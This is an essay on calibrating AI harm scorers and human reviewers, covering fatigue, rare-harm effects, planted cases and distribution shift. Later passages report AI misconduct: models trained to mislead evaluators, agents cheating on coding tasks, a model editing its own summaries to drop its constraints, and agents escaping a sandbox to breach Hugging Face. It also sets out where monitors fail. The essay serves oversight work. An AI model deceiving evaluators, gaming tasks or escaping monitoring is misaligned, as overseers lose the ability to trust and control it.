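When reviewers disagree, whether a scorer is calibrated depends on how their verdicts are turned into labels. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call each of 100 outputs harmful, and a scorer gives every output 0.6. The scorer is calibrated if each label is the verdict of one randomly chosen reviewer. If the labels are instead the majority verdicts of a large panel, which would call all 100 outputs harmful, the scores are 40 percentage points too low.

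Treating disagreement as error makes most sense when the policy is clear, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. There is more reason to preserve the range of labels when the policy doesn't settle the question, as with the phishing explanation. An operator can get some idea of which situation applies by showing reviewers the same outputs again a few weeks later. The disagreement probably comes from slips if reviewers reverse their own verdicts, and from different standards if they repeat them.

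In both cases, it is better to store every reviewer's label than only the majority label. An operator can compute the majority later but can't recover the individual labels from it. Someone still has to decide whether to block a contested output. Whoever writes the policy should make that decision, so that it doesn't depend on which reviewer was on duty.

### Outputs that nobody can judge

In the security study, human reviewers could label an analysis "uncertain" if the available material didn't support a reliable verdict. Li and colleagues excluded these cases, leaving 59, 54 and 58 analyses from the three models. This avoids testing the jury against people's guesses, but it also makes agreement look better because the hardest cases are gone. The second expert gave a definite verdict on only 54 of the 59 analyses that the first reviewer had labelled, so whether a case can be judged depends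 partly on the reviewer.

Leaving out cases that reviewers can't decide can also bias a rate. Suppose reviewers answer "cannot tell" for 100 of the 2,000 flagged outputs and label the other 1,900 correctly, 570 of them as harmful. The harmful share is 30% among the labelled outputs, but in the whole queue it could be anywhere from 28.5% (if none of the 100 is harmful) to 33.5% (if all are).

That range is tolerable for most purposes, but ten such answers among the 1,000 outputs in the random audit could represent anywhere from zero to about 10,000 misses. The operator should follow up on each one by finding the missing logs or asking a specialist.

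### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers can also change their minds about what to look for. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, developers who graded a language model's outputs kept revising their criteria, partly because reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. Because the criteria depended on the outputs, a new model or prompt could change them again, and people might have to regrade.

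*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks how much of this is a real change in reviewers' standards and how much is a reaction to the outputs they happened to see. If reviewers have learned about a harm they used to overlook, the operator should regrade old labels before fitting anything to them. If a week of extreme outputs has merely made ordinary ones look mild, regrading would spread the distortion to the old labels.

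*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured the drift directly by having the same people rate research ideas in two waves, with some ideas from the first wave repeated in the second as controls. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control ideas from that person's other second-wave ratings. For example, if someone rated a control idea 5 in the first wave and 6 in the second, their rating of 7 for a new idea would be corrected to 6. The researchers had also fitted a model evaluator to the first wave, so its standard stayed fixed while people's standards could change. A recalibration map fitted to reviewers' labels has the same problem, because it keeps the standard behind those labels even if the reviewers' standards later change.

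An operator could check whether reviewers' standards have changed by mixing the same 100 old outputs into the queue every few months. Suppose reviewers labelled 30 of them harmful in January and 38 in June, with ten labels changing to "harmful" and two to "harmless". The share labelled harmful rose by 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the reviewers have apparently become stricter. Without the repeated outputs, the operator might mistake stricter labelling for more dangerous traffic.

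### Reviewers misled by persuasive outputs

An AI system can also lower its reviewers' accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that earn high ratings. When the training reward was an imperfect measure of correctness, the model learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong.

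For comparison, the model was also trained with a reward based on the true answers. Its correctness went up, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators wrongly approved far fewer outputs than after ordinary training. On reading-comprehension questions, the model's explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure". On programming tasks, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the imperfect reward used in ordinary training caused much of the problem, and that RLHF doesn't have to make a model misleading.

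*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) studied people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to judge an answer by how many references it had rather than whether they were genuine and relevant. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, so experience alone may not protect reviewers from a well-presented wrong answer.

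Calibration can go wrong when reviewers' sensitivity falls without anyone noticing. Suppose a new model is just as harmful as the old one but more persuasive, so reviewers recognise 60% of its harmful outputs instead of 80%. They then label 21.5% of the queue harmful instead of 27.5%. If the operator applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old sensitivity, the estimate is 22% for the new model, compared with 30% for the old one, so the new model looks safer. The operator has to remeasure reviewers' sensitivity on harmful outputs from each new model, using evidence that doesn't depend on presentation. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, running a reported exploit to see whether it works.

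### Searching labels for systematic errors

Sparse autoencoder features can help explain a risk score, and they can also show what influenced the labels. Movva and colleagues represented the difference between two responses with 32 features, of which about four were active for any pair. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning the vote, holding length constant.

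On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. Many of the requests were toxic, and the winning response was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model, which scores responses, on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in other abilities. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

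The users hadn't necessarily made mistakes, since the site has them pick the better response, not the safer one. The audit showed that their votes measured something different from what a safety test measures. Reviewers with a written policy should be less prone to this, but the same regression would show whether, for instance, they call outputs harmful more often when the outputs contain swearing.

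A feature's effect can have an innocent explanation, so someone has to read the outputs before changing any labels. In another dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that these responses probably lost because sustainability had nothing to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seemed unlikely to be the reason, since most annotators leaned to the political centre or left.

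In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a reward model's features to find individual doubtful labels. They trained the model on about 102,000 pairs of responses and picked out 32 features that GPT-4o rated as strongly related to safety. They then scored each pair by how much safer the preferred response looked on those features. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs and retraining raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for a small model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for a larger one. Removing a random 4% had little effect. Removing more of the low-scoring pairs brought no further gain, probably because the method began to discard unusual but correct labels.

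Such an audit has trouble finding errors that all reviewers share. Shi and colleagues took their features from a model trained on the same labels they were checking. If reviewers labeled nearly all security code as harmful, the model would learn to do the same, and the few correct labels would look like mistakes.

Removing doubtful labels can also make a calibration estimate less accurate, even when it improves training. If an operator deleted 80 doubtful "harmful" labels from the 2,000 in the queue, the observed rate would drop from 27.5% to 24.5%, further from the true 30%. It is better to send those outputs to new reviewers who haven't seen the old labels, along with a random sample of outputs whose labels raised no suspicion. The random sample shows how many errors the feature search missed.

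## Reviewer time and fatigue

If reviewers need four minutes per output, the 2,000 flagged outputs in the hypothetical month take 133 hours to review, and a random audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs takes another 67. Two people could finish in 20 working days if each read for five hours a day, or 75 outputs.

These hours find harm at very different rates. In the queue, reviewers come across a harmful output about every 13 minutes. In the audit, they would need about 166 hours to find one. Extra work also varies a great deal in cost:

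| Change | Extra hours per month | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the next 18,000 outputs by score | 1,200 | About 300 more harmful outputs |
| Second reviewer for every output | 200 | A measure of agreement, and fewer slips |
| Second reviewer only for outputs labelled harmful | 40 | Removes most false "harmful" labels |
| Audit 25,000 outputs instead of 1,000 | 1,600 | About 10 misses found instead of 0.4 |

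The third row assumes the imperfect reviewers from the previous section, who would label about 600 of the 3,000 outputs harmful.

Four minutes per output is an assumption, and the right figure depends mostly on the output's length. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people rated 76 research proposals of about 25 words each in 16 minutes on average, or roughly 13 seconds per proposal. At that pace, four minutes is enough for about 480 words, which covers many chatbot answers but not a long agent session. If 5% of the 3,000 outputs were agent sessions that took an hour each to review, the total review time would rise from 200 hours to 340.

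### A simulated reviewer who tires

The table also assumes that reviewers judge the last output of the day as well as the first. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan asks what happens if they don't. He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to be hard, and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 fit only to be blocked. They include ambiguous actions, such as installing a software package, and disguised attacks. A guard scores each action, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. It lets the action run if the score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to a person. Each decision has a cost:

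| Correct label | Let through | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With a perfect reviewer, escalating all 125 actions incurs a penalty of 73 points, and letting them all through incurs 1,810. The policy with the lowest penalty for this guard was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also escalating nearly every safe one. This result depends on the penalty of 50, which Turan chose, and on a test set in which two thirds of the actions are dangerous.

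He then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. The slope is 0.02 and the lowest reliability, r_min, is 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and only one in five from the 65th onwards. The simulation gave these results:

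| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer fewer actions stopped more of the dangerous ones. According to the study, overloaded reviewers are also a security weakness, which is another reason not to send them routine actions.

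No human reviewers took part in this work. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, and he presents the result as a consequence of that assumption. He also set the reference labels by himself. To see how contestable they were, he had a language model label the actions in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance). The three sets of labels had a kappa of 0.52, which counts as moderate agreement, and the majority label matched his 74% of the time. These results give some indication of how ambiguous the actions are, but they don't measure how much human reviewers would agree or how they would tire.

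The share of harmful outputs that reviewers catch depends heavily on their capacity, which has not been measured. Suppose the two reviewers in the invented month follow Turan's formula and recover fully overnight. Over a day of 75 outputs, they would catch 91% of harmful outputs if their capacity were 50, 67% if it were 25, and 51% if it were 10.

### Deferring according to fatigue and capacity

Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on learning to defer, in which a system learns whether to decide a case itself or pass it to a person. Most such systems treat the person's accuracy as fixed. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present a system called FALCON that takes the person's workload into account. Its simulated experts improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve:

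accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor)/(1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here k sets how steep the decline is, and m is the case at which it is steepest. The accuracy of one of the paper's example experts peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. In a session of 100 cases, that expert would be right about 92% of the time at the 20th case, 73% at the 50th and 53% at the 80th. FALCON takes as input the case and the number of cases the expert has already judged. It learns by trial and reward when to defer to the expert, within a limit on the expert's total workload.

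On a standard set of images in 100 categories, FALCON scored 79.6 with experts who stayed sharp and 72.4 with experts who tired quickly. The score averages accuracy over different divisions of the work between person and machine. The best of the four older methods scored 78.8 and 67.4, so accounting for fatigue helped more when experts tired quickly. However, the experts were again simulated with formulas.

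The paper does include one fatigue curve from real people. In a 1997 study, the share of cancers that mammogram readers recognised fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Zhang and colleagues applied this decline to their simulated experts on images of colon tissue, and FALCON still did better than the other methods. This decline is far milder than in Turan's formula, where a reviewer can go from perfect to 20% in 40 reviews.

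Even a mild decline in a reviewer's sensitivity can make extra reviews counterproductive. If sensitivity falls by 12 percentage points over 100 outputs, each extra output lowers it by 0.12 points for everything the reviewer reads later that day. In a day of 75 flagged outputs, about 22 are harmful, and on average 11 of those come after the extra one. The reviewer therefore misses an expected 11 × 0.0012, or about 0.013, more of them. The expected gain is the chance that the extra output is harmful, multiplied by a sensitivity of about 0.72. The gain equals the loss when that chance is just under 2%. The 18,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs are 1.7% harmful, so adding a few of them to an already full day would not increase the number of harmful outputs caught. Reviewing them could still be worthwhile for measuring the scorer.

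Fatigue can also distort the calibration curve if reviewers start each day with the highest scores. At the mammogram readers' rates, they would recognise 78% of harmful outputs in the top band but only 66% in the lowest, which they read last. If they read the outputs in random order, they would miss about the same share in every band, which is easier to correct.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) deals with capacity rather than fatigue. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each member of a team is to judge a given case correctly, then assigns all the cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one person's verdict on each training case, and the operator can change the limits from day to day as people take time off. In simulated fraud detection with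 nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

This kind of assignment can bias the labels used for calibration. If the strictest reviewer gets most of the high-scoring outputs, that reviewer's strictness will look like higher risk. Randomly assigning reviewers some outputs from every score band would reveal the problem.

### Missing what is rare

Reviewers' labels also depend on how often they encounter harm. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

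Many later experiments found the same thing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly. Radiologists and security officers shifted about as much as novices.

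The true shift may be smaller, because the effects were larger in small studies, which can be a sign of selective publication. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and very few went below 1%, so they are weak evidence about an audit in which 0.04% of outputs are harmful.

Lapses of attention, as well as a stricter standard, could explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to such lapses.

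### Widening the category

Levari and colleagues found that people can also react the opposite way. In their first study, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The same happened when the researchers announced the change in advance, and when they told people to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

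The experiment closest to reviewing AI outputs had 84 students act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal would give participants an itch-causing plant and present it as a remedy for itching. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for some students, those students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. Dolan (2022) reports in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* that psychologists later extended the finding to judgments of women's body weight.

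*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile the two effects. Fifty-one people judged coloured dots while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%, once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue became rare, they called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first kept their stricter standard in the version without it.

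Feedback probably leads people to give fewer "yes" answers because it shows them how many of those answers are false alarms. Without feedback, people may notice only that they keep saying "no" and start to wonder whether they are too strict.

Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which withholding feedback removed the extra caution without reliably widening the category. Widening may therefore not be the bigger danger for reviewers of AI outputs, even though they seldom learn the right answer straight away. Which effect is stronger may depend on the output. Reviewers searching a long transcript for one dangerous command may stop looking carefully if they rarely find anything. Deciding whether an explanation of phishing is harmful requires drawing a line, and Levari and colleagues found that people widen the category in judgments of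 this kind.

### What each effect does to a calibration curve

Suppose that reviewers of the invented queue either miss 30% of harmful outputs or start to call 10% of harmless ones harmful:

| Flagged band | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful if reviewers miss 30% | Labelled harmful if they widen the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 7% | 19% |
| Middle | 40% | 28% | 46% |
| Top | 73% | 51% | 76% |

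When reviewers miss harm, the estimated risk is too low, mostly in the top band. The estimate is too high if they widen the category of harm, mostly in the lowest band, where there are more harmless outputs to relabel. In practice, though, the extra "harmful" labels would probably fall mainly on borderline outputs, whatever their scores.

In the random audit, calling harmless outputs harmful distorts the estimate far more than overlooking harmful ones. If reviewers overlook 30% of harmful outputs, the average estimate falls from 400 misses to 280, but if they call just 1% of harmless outputs harmful, it rises by nearly 10,000.

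Widening can also hide an improvement. If a new model produces half as many harmful outputs, reviewers may start labeling as harmful some outputs they used to accept, so the number of harmful labels falls by less than half. The scores would then appear to need less correction than they really do. Showing reviewers some old outputs again, as described in the previous section, is a way to check for this that takes fairly little of their time.

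### Choosing which outputs to read

An operator who can't read the whole queue could start with outputs scored near the threshold for stopping them. With the earlier threshold of 36%, 50 labels from the middle band led to the wrong decision about a third of the time. Twenty hours of reading, at four minutes per output, gives 300 labels and reduces that error rate to about 8%. Outputs near the threshold are likely to be the hardest in the queue, so they may take longer to read and reviewers may disagree about them more often. Their labels also provide little information about the rest of the curve.

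When reviewers label outputs in score bands that have few labels, the operator can estimate parts of the calibration curve that would otherwise depend on extrapolation. For example, reviewing the earlier sample of 500 from the 18,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs takes 33 hours. These labels need sampling weights before the operator combines them with others.

A plain random audit is the only one of these that covers the outputs that look safest, but a large one may cause reviewers to miss more harmful outputs. If they read 25,000 unflagged outputs mixed in with the queue, only 2.3% of what they see is harmful, compared with 30% in the queue alone. If they responded as Wolfe's participants did, they would miss 30% of harmful outputs instead of 7%. They would then find 420 of the 600 in the queue instead of 558, plus about seven in the audit. It would be better to keep the queue separate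 and add known harmful outputs to the audit.

### Planting known cases

Planted cases are outputs whose correct label the operator already knows. Adding 50 harmful ones to an audit of 1,000 outputs takes a little over three hours of extra reading. If reviewers recognise 40 of them as harmful, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

But the planted cases also raise the share of harmful outputs that reviewers see from 0.04% to nearly 5%. That may make reviewers more alert, so the 80% applies only to audits with about as many planted cases. An operator who plants cases for one week and removes them for the rest of the year would probably overestimate reviewers' sensitivity for the other 51 weeks. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, especially if the operator reuses them or takes them all from old incidents. The operator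 must remove the planted cases before estimating misses, since each one left in would count as 998.

It's less clear that planted cases make reviewers better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. In an audit, where one false alarm does so much damage, the added false alarms could outweigh the benefit unless a second person checks every "harmful" label.

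*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared planted cases with double screening and found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity. The comparison is fairly relevant because the paper gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as 0.115%, close to the invented base rate. Planted cases therefore seem more useful for measuring reviewers than for replacing a second reviewer.

The operator also has to decide when to tell reviewers how they did. Immediate feedback on every output would mostly confirm "harmless" labels and could make reviewers too strict about what they call harmful. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after each trial was associated with a larger shift, while summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect. A weekly summary therefore looks safer, although the evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

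### Breaks, rotation and model reviewers

Breaks add paid time, but reviewers may find enough extra harmful outputs to make up for it. Reading 100 outputs takes 400 minutes, so one 15-minute break halfway adds just under 4%. If sensitivity falls steadily from 78% to 66% and a break restores it completely, average sensitivity rises from 72% to 75%, and reviewers find about 4% more harmful outputs. Real breaks probably restore sensitivity only in part, although they could also help with mind wandering. They don't seem to prevent a category from widening, since this still happened when Levari and colleagues let participants rest after every 50 dots or 24 proposals.

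Rotating reviewers between the queue and the audit keeps any one person from spending weeks without seeing anything harmful. But if the whole team changes over at once, a difference in strictness between the outgoing and incoming reviewers can look like a change in the traffic. Staggering the changes and having both groups label some of the same outputs makes it possible to tell the two apart.

Model reviewers save the most time. Suppose a model reads the 2,000 flagged outputs and passes 1,000 of them to people, including 570 of the 600 harmful ones. This saves people 67 hours, but the discarded half gets no human labels unless they also read a sample of it. Harmful outputs also rise from 30% to 57% of what people read, and the experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests they might become more lenient towards borderline outputs.

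An operator could combine several of these methods within the original 200 hours:

| Reading | Outputs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs that the model reviewer passes on | 1,000 | 67 |
| Random sample of the flagged outputs it discards | 150 | 10 |
| Audit of 500 outputs from each of the two unflagged bands | 1,000 | 67 |
| Planted harmful outputs | 100 | 7 |
| Second reading of outputs labelled harmful | about 550 | 37 |
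| Breaks | | 12 |

If the operator shuffles all the first readings together, about 30% of what reviewers see is harmful, as in the original queue, but about 25 harmful outputs that the model reviewer discarded go unread. An operator about to change the threshold could also move some of the 33 hours spent on the lowest-scoring outputs to labeling outputs that score near the threshold, but would then know even less about the harmful outputs missed among those that look safest.

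## Failures unlike those already labelled

An operator fits a recalibration map to old labels and uses it on new outputs, so the map can become wrong when the outputs change. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and the remedy depends on what has changed.

The base rate changes if, for example, more users start asking for help with attacks. The mix of outputs changes if a cooking website connects to the model and recipes become three times as common. The link between features and harm changes if outputs with the same features become more dangerous, perhaps because a new model gives working instructions where the old one gave vague ones in the same format.

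### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in the base rate alone has an exact correction:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds/old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that a randomly chosen output is harmful. If the base rate in the invented month rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the prior odds go from 1 in 999 to 1 in 199, a factor of 5.02. A calibrated probability of 0.40 has odds of 0.667, which become 3.35, or a probability of 0.77. The three bands of flagged outputs change as follows:

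| Flagged band | Share harmful before | Share harmful after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 36% |
| Middle | 40% | 77% |
| Top | 73% | 93% |

The queue grows from 2,000 outputs to about 4,400, and precision rises from 30% to 68%. The scorer still catches 60% of harmful outputs. But if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should now stop the lowest band too, because 36% of its outputs are harmful, which is above the threshold of 20%.

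The operator can estimate the new base rate without new labels by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the scorer instead of the reviewers. The scorer now flags 0.44% of outputs. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.86%, that implies a base rate of 0.5%.

This goes badly wrong if the extra flags have another cause. Suppose the number of harmful outputs hasn't changed, but new recipe traffic adds 2,400 false alarms. The queue is again about 4,400 outputs long, so the formula gives the same base rate of 0.5%, and the operator raises 0.40 to 0.77, but precision has actually fallen to 14%. Labels on 50 random flagged outputs would be enough to distinguish 14% from 68%.

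### Why the correction fails for other changes

The base-rate correction multiplies every output's odds by the same number, but a change in the mix of outputs affects some scores more than others. Suppose the 700 outputs in the middle band are half recipes, of which 10% are harmful, and half chemistry answers, of which 70% are harmful, so 40% of the band is harmful. If the recipes triple, the band has 1,050 recipes and 350 chemistry answers, and 25% of it is harmful. The month's harmful outputs rise from 1,000 to 1,070, so the correction would raise the band's 0.40 to about 0.42.

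If the operator can tell recipes from chemistry answers, they can still use the old labels. Counting each recipe label three times gives (3 × 35 + 245)/(3 × 350 + 350) = 25%, the right answer. This is called importance weighting, and it requires some old labels for every kind of output that is now common.

Weighting doesn't work when the link between features and harm has changed, because the old labels reflect how harmful such outputs used to be. If 90% of a new model's chemistry answers are harmful, compared with 70% of the old model's, reviewers can detect the change only by labelling the new model's answers.

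### Calibrated and never flagged

A novel failure is a kind of harmful output missing from the labels used for fitting. Suppose one appears 300 times in the invented month, on top of the 1,000 harmful outputs already there. The scorer gives each of these 300 outputs a raw score of 0.05, the same score it gives to 500,000 harmless outputs.

Even a recalibration map fitted to correct labels on every output couldn't separate the 300 harmful outputs from the 500,000 harmless ones. It would give all of them the same probability of harm, 0.06%. That is perfectly calibrated because it equals the share that are harmful, but no sensible threshold would flag them. Stopping them all would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 1,667 times as bad as a false alarm. Sending them all to reviewers would take about 33,000 hours at four minutes each.

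Reviewers can't detect the problem from the flagged queue, which still has 2,000 outputs, 30% of them harmful, although the scorer's sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 46%. A random audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain 0.7 harmful ones on average, up from 0.4, and half the time it would contain none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 outputs with that score, which would take 333 hours.

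### New features, other scorers and outside reports

A new feature could separate the 300 harmful outputs from the harmless ones. Suppose the operator adds a feature that is active in 240 of the harmful outputs and 2,000 of the 500,000 harmless ones. After a refit, the scorer can give these 2,240 outputs an 11% probability of harm and the rest about 0.01%. Reviewers could read all 2,240 in 149 hours, finding a harmful output about every 37 minutes. But as with the wrong medicine dose described earlier, somebody has to know about the failure before they can build a feature for it.

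A second scorer may catch a failure that the first misses, especially if it reads different evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a prompted GPT-4o to monitor an AI agent for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning the agent writes before acting) as well as its actions. The agent often stated openly that it planned to cheat, while the resulting code could be hard to recognise as cheating.

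The second scorer also has to receive the output to catch the failure. Kramár and colleagues consider language models more robust to distribution shift than probes, but their two-stage design treats any prompt with a low enough probe score as harmless without running the language model on it. The 300 outputs would probably score that low. Sampling 5% of unflagged activity at random, as OpenAI does, would send about 15 of them to the second scorer.

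People can also report failures that no scorer flagged. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a framework under which any OpenAI employee can flag misalignment for investigation and ask the company to publish it. In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its own work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. A scorer trained on harmful answers to users could easily lack a feature for detecting such edits.

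A report gives the operator examples to label and search for, but doesn't show how common such failures are. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't reflect how often misalignment occurs, and its search of users' reactions, described earlier, doesn't either. If a search for outputs similar to a reported one finds 20 harmful cases, the operator can use them to train a new feature but should exclude them, like planted cases, from the random audit's estimate of misses.

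### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Tests of real scorers show that changes in the mix of inputs are difficult to handle, even without a new kind of harm. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for Gemini mainly on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of data absent from training, including long prompts, existing jailbreaks and attacks generated by an automated system. Training on long prompts as well would have cost more than ten times as much.

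Prompt length affects the score because the simplest probe averages over tokens. Suppose 50 dangerous tokens each contribute 6 to a probe's log-odds before averaging, and every other token contributes −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the score is 0.88. If the same 50 tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −1.96 and the score is 0.12.

One of the new probes instead computes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result. In the example, that would be 6 for both prompts. But a long prompt has more windows that could score high by accident. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 for each window, a prompt with 100 windows would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one with 10,000 about 10% of the time. An operator should therefore check calibration separately for short and long inputs.

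The new designs largely solved the problem of long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation also required varied training data. Jailbreaks remained a problem, as did multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included such conversations. The probes also did little to stop adaptive attackers, who change their prompts in response to the defence. When a request is blocked, these attackers try another wording, so the attacks that eventually succeed tend to be the ones that score low.

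*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal details in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese. The developers couldn't train on customers' personal details, so they used text written by language models. They then tested the probes on similar text, on a mixture that included text formatted more like real messages, and on real messages.

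Probes on sparse autoencoder features lost less recall on the real messages than probes on raw activations did. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model for both, the autoencoder probe had an F1 score of 96%, while prompting the model gave 51%. Rakuten deployed the autoencoder probes.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that autoencoder features usually generalise better. Most earlier studies found no such advantage, as Goodfire acknowledges, and raw activations did better on English-only data. A smaller model fine-tuned for the task found complete personal details as often as the autoencoder probes did, and partial matches more often. Goodfire also cut all text into 128-token pieces, which avoids much of the length problem that affected the Gemini probes.

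The Rakuten test also included no new kind of target. A phone number is personal information in both invented and real messages, so the link between the text and the correct label stayed much the same while the mix of messages changed. Passing a similar test gives an operator some reason to trust a scorer on real versions of known harms, but little reason to trust it on harms missing from the invented data.

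Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that WildGuard was badly calibrated on jailbreak prompts, and that guard models' calibration varied with which model had written the response. The guards they tested are now old, but the second finding suggests that an operator should recheck calibration whenever the monitored model changes, even if the scorer stays the same.

### Why the guarantees lapse

The guarantees of risk control hold only while new outputs come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In the earlier example, the operator could release the lowest flagged band under a budget of 15% because only 10 of its 100 labelled outputs were harmful. Suppose the whole band contains 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and then 200 outputs with a new kind of harm enter it. The share of harmful outputs rises from 10% to 25% (300 of 1,200), but the operator's calculation still puts the band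 within budget because it uses only the old labels.

More labels from before the change would not help, because they would make the estimate of the old 10% share more precise and the operator more confident in a threshold that is no longer safe. Importance weighting can correct some risk-control methods when only the mix of outputs has changed and the operator knows by how much, but it can't assign a useful weight to a kind of output that has no labels.

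An operator can at least calculate how much damage an unfamiliar group could do. If a share q of released outputs is unlike anything reviewers have labelled, and the familiar outputs are within a budget α, then the overall share of harm is at most

(1 − q) × α + q

This assumes the worst, that every unfamiliar output is harmful. With a budget of 15% and 5% unfamiliar outputs, the limit rises only to about 19%. With the stricter budget of 0.05% suggested earlier for unflagged outputs, even 0.1% unfamiliar outputs would triple the limit, to 0.15%. Strict guarantees for rare harms are therefore the easiest to break. The calculation also requires a way to recognise unfamiliar outputs, but a novel failure may look ordinary.

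### Replaying the July incident

An operator can also test a scorer by running it on records of a past failure. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, replaying the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

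The monitors were not running during the original evaluation, so the replay shows only that current monitors can recognise that behaviour if they receive it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation.

This kind of failure was no longer new by the time of the replay, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the incident and the designers knew what the agents had done. Even if they didn't tune the monitors on the recording, a system designed after an incident will probably do better on that incident than on the next one. A harder test would replay an incident through a version of the monitors finished before anyone knew about that incident.

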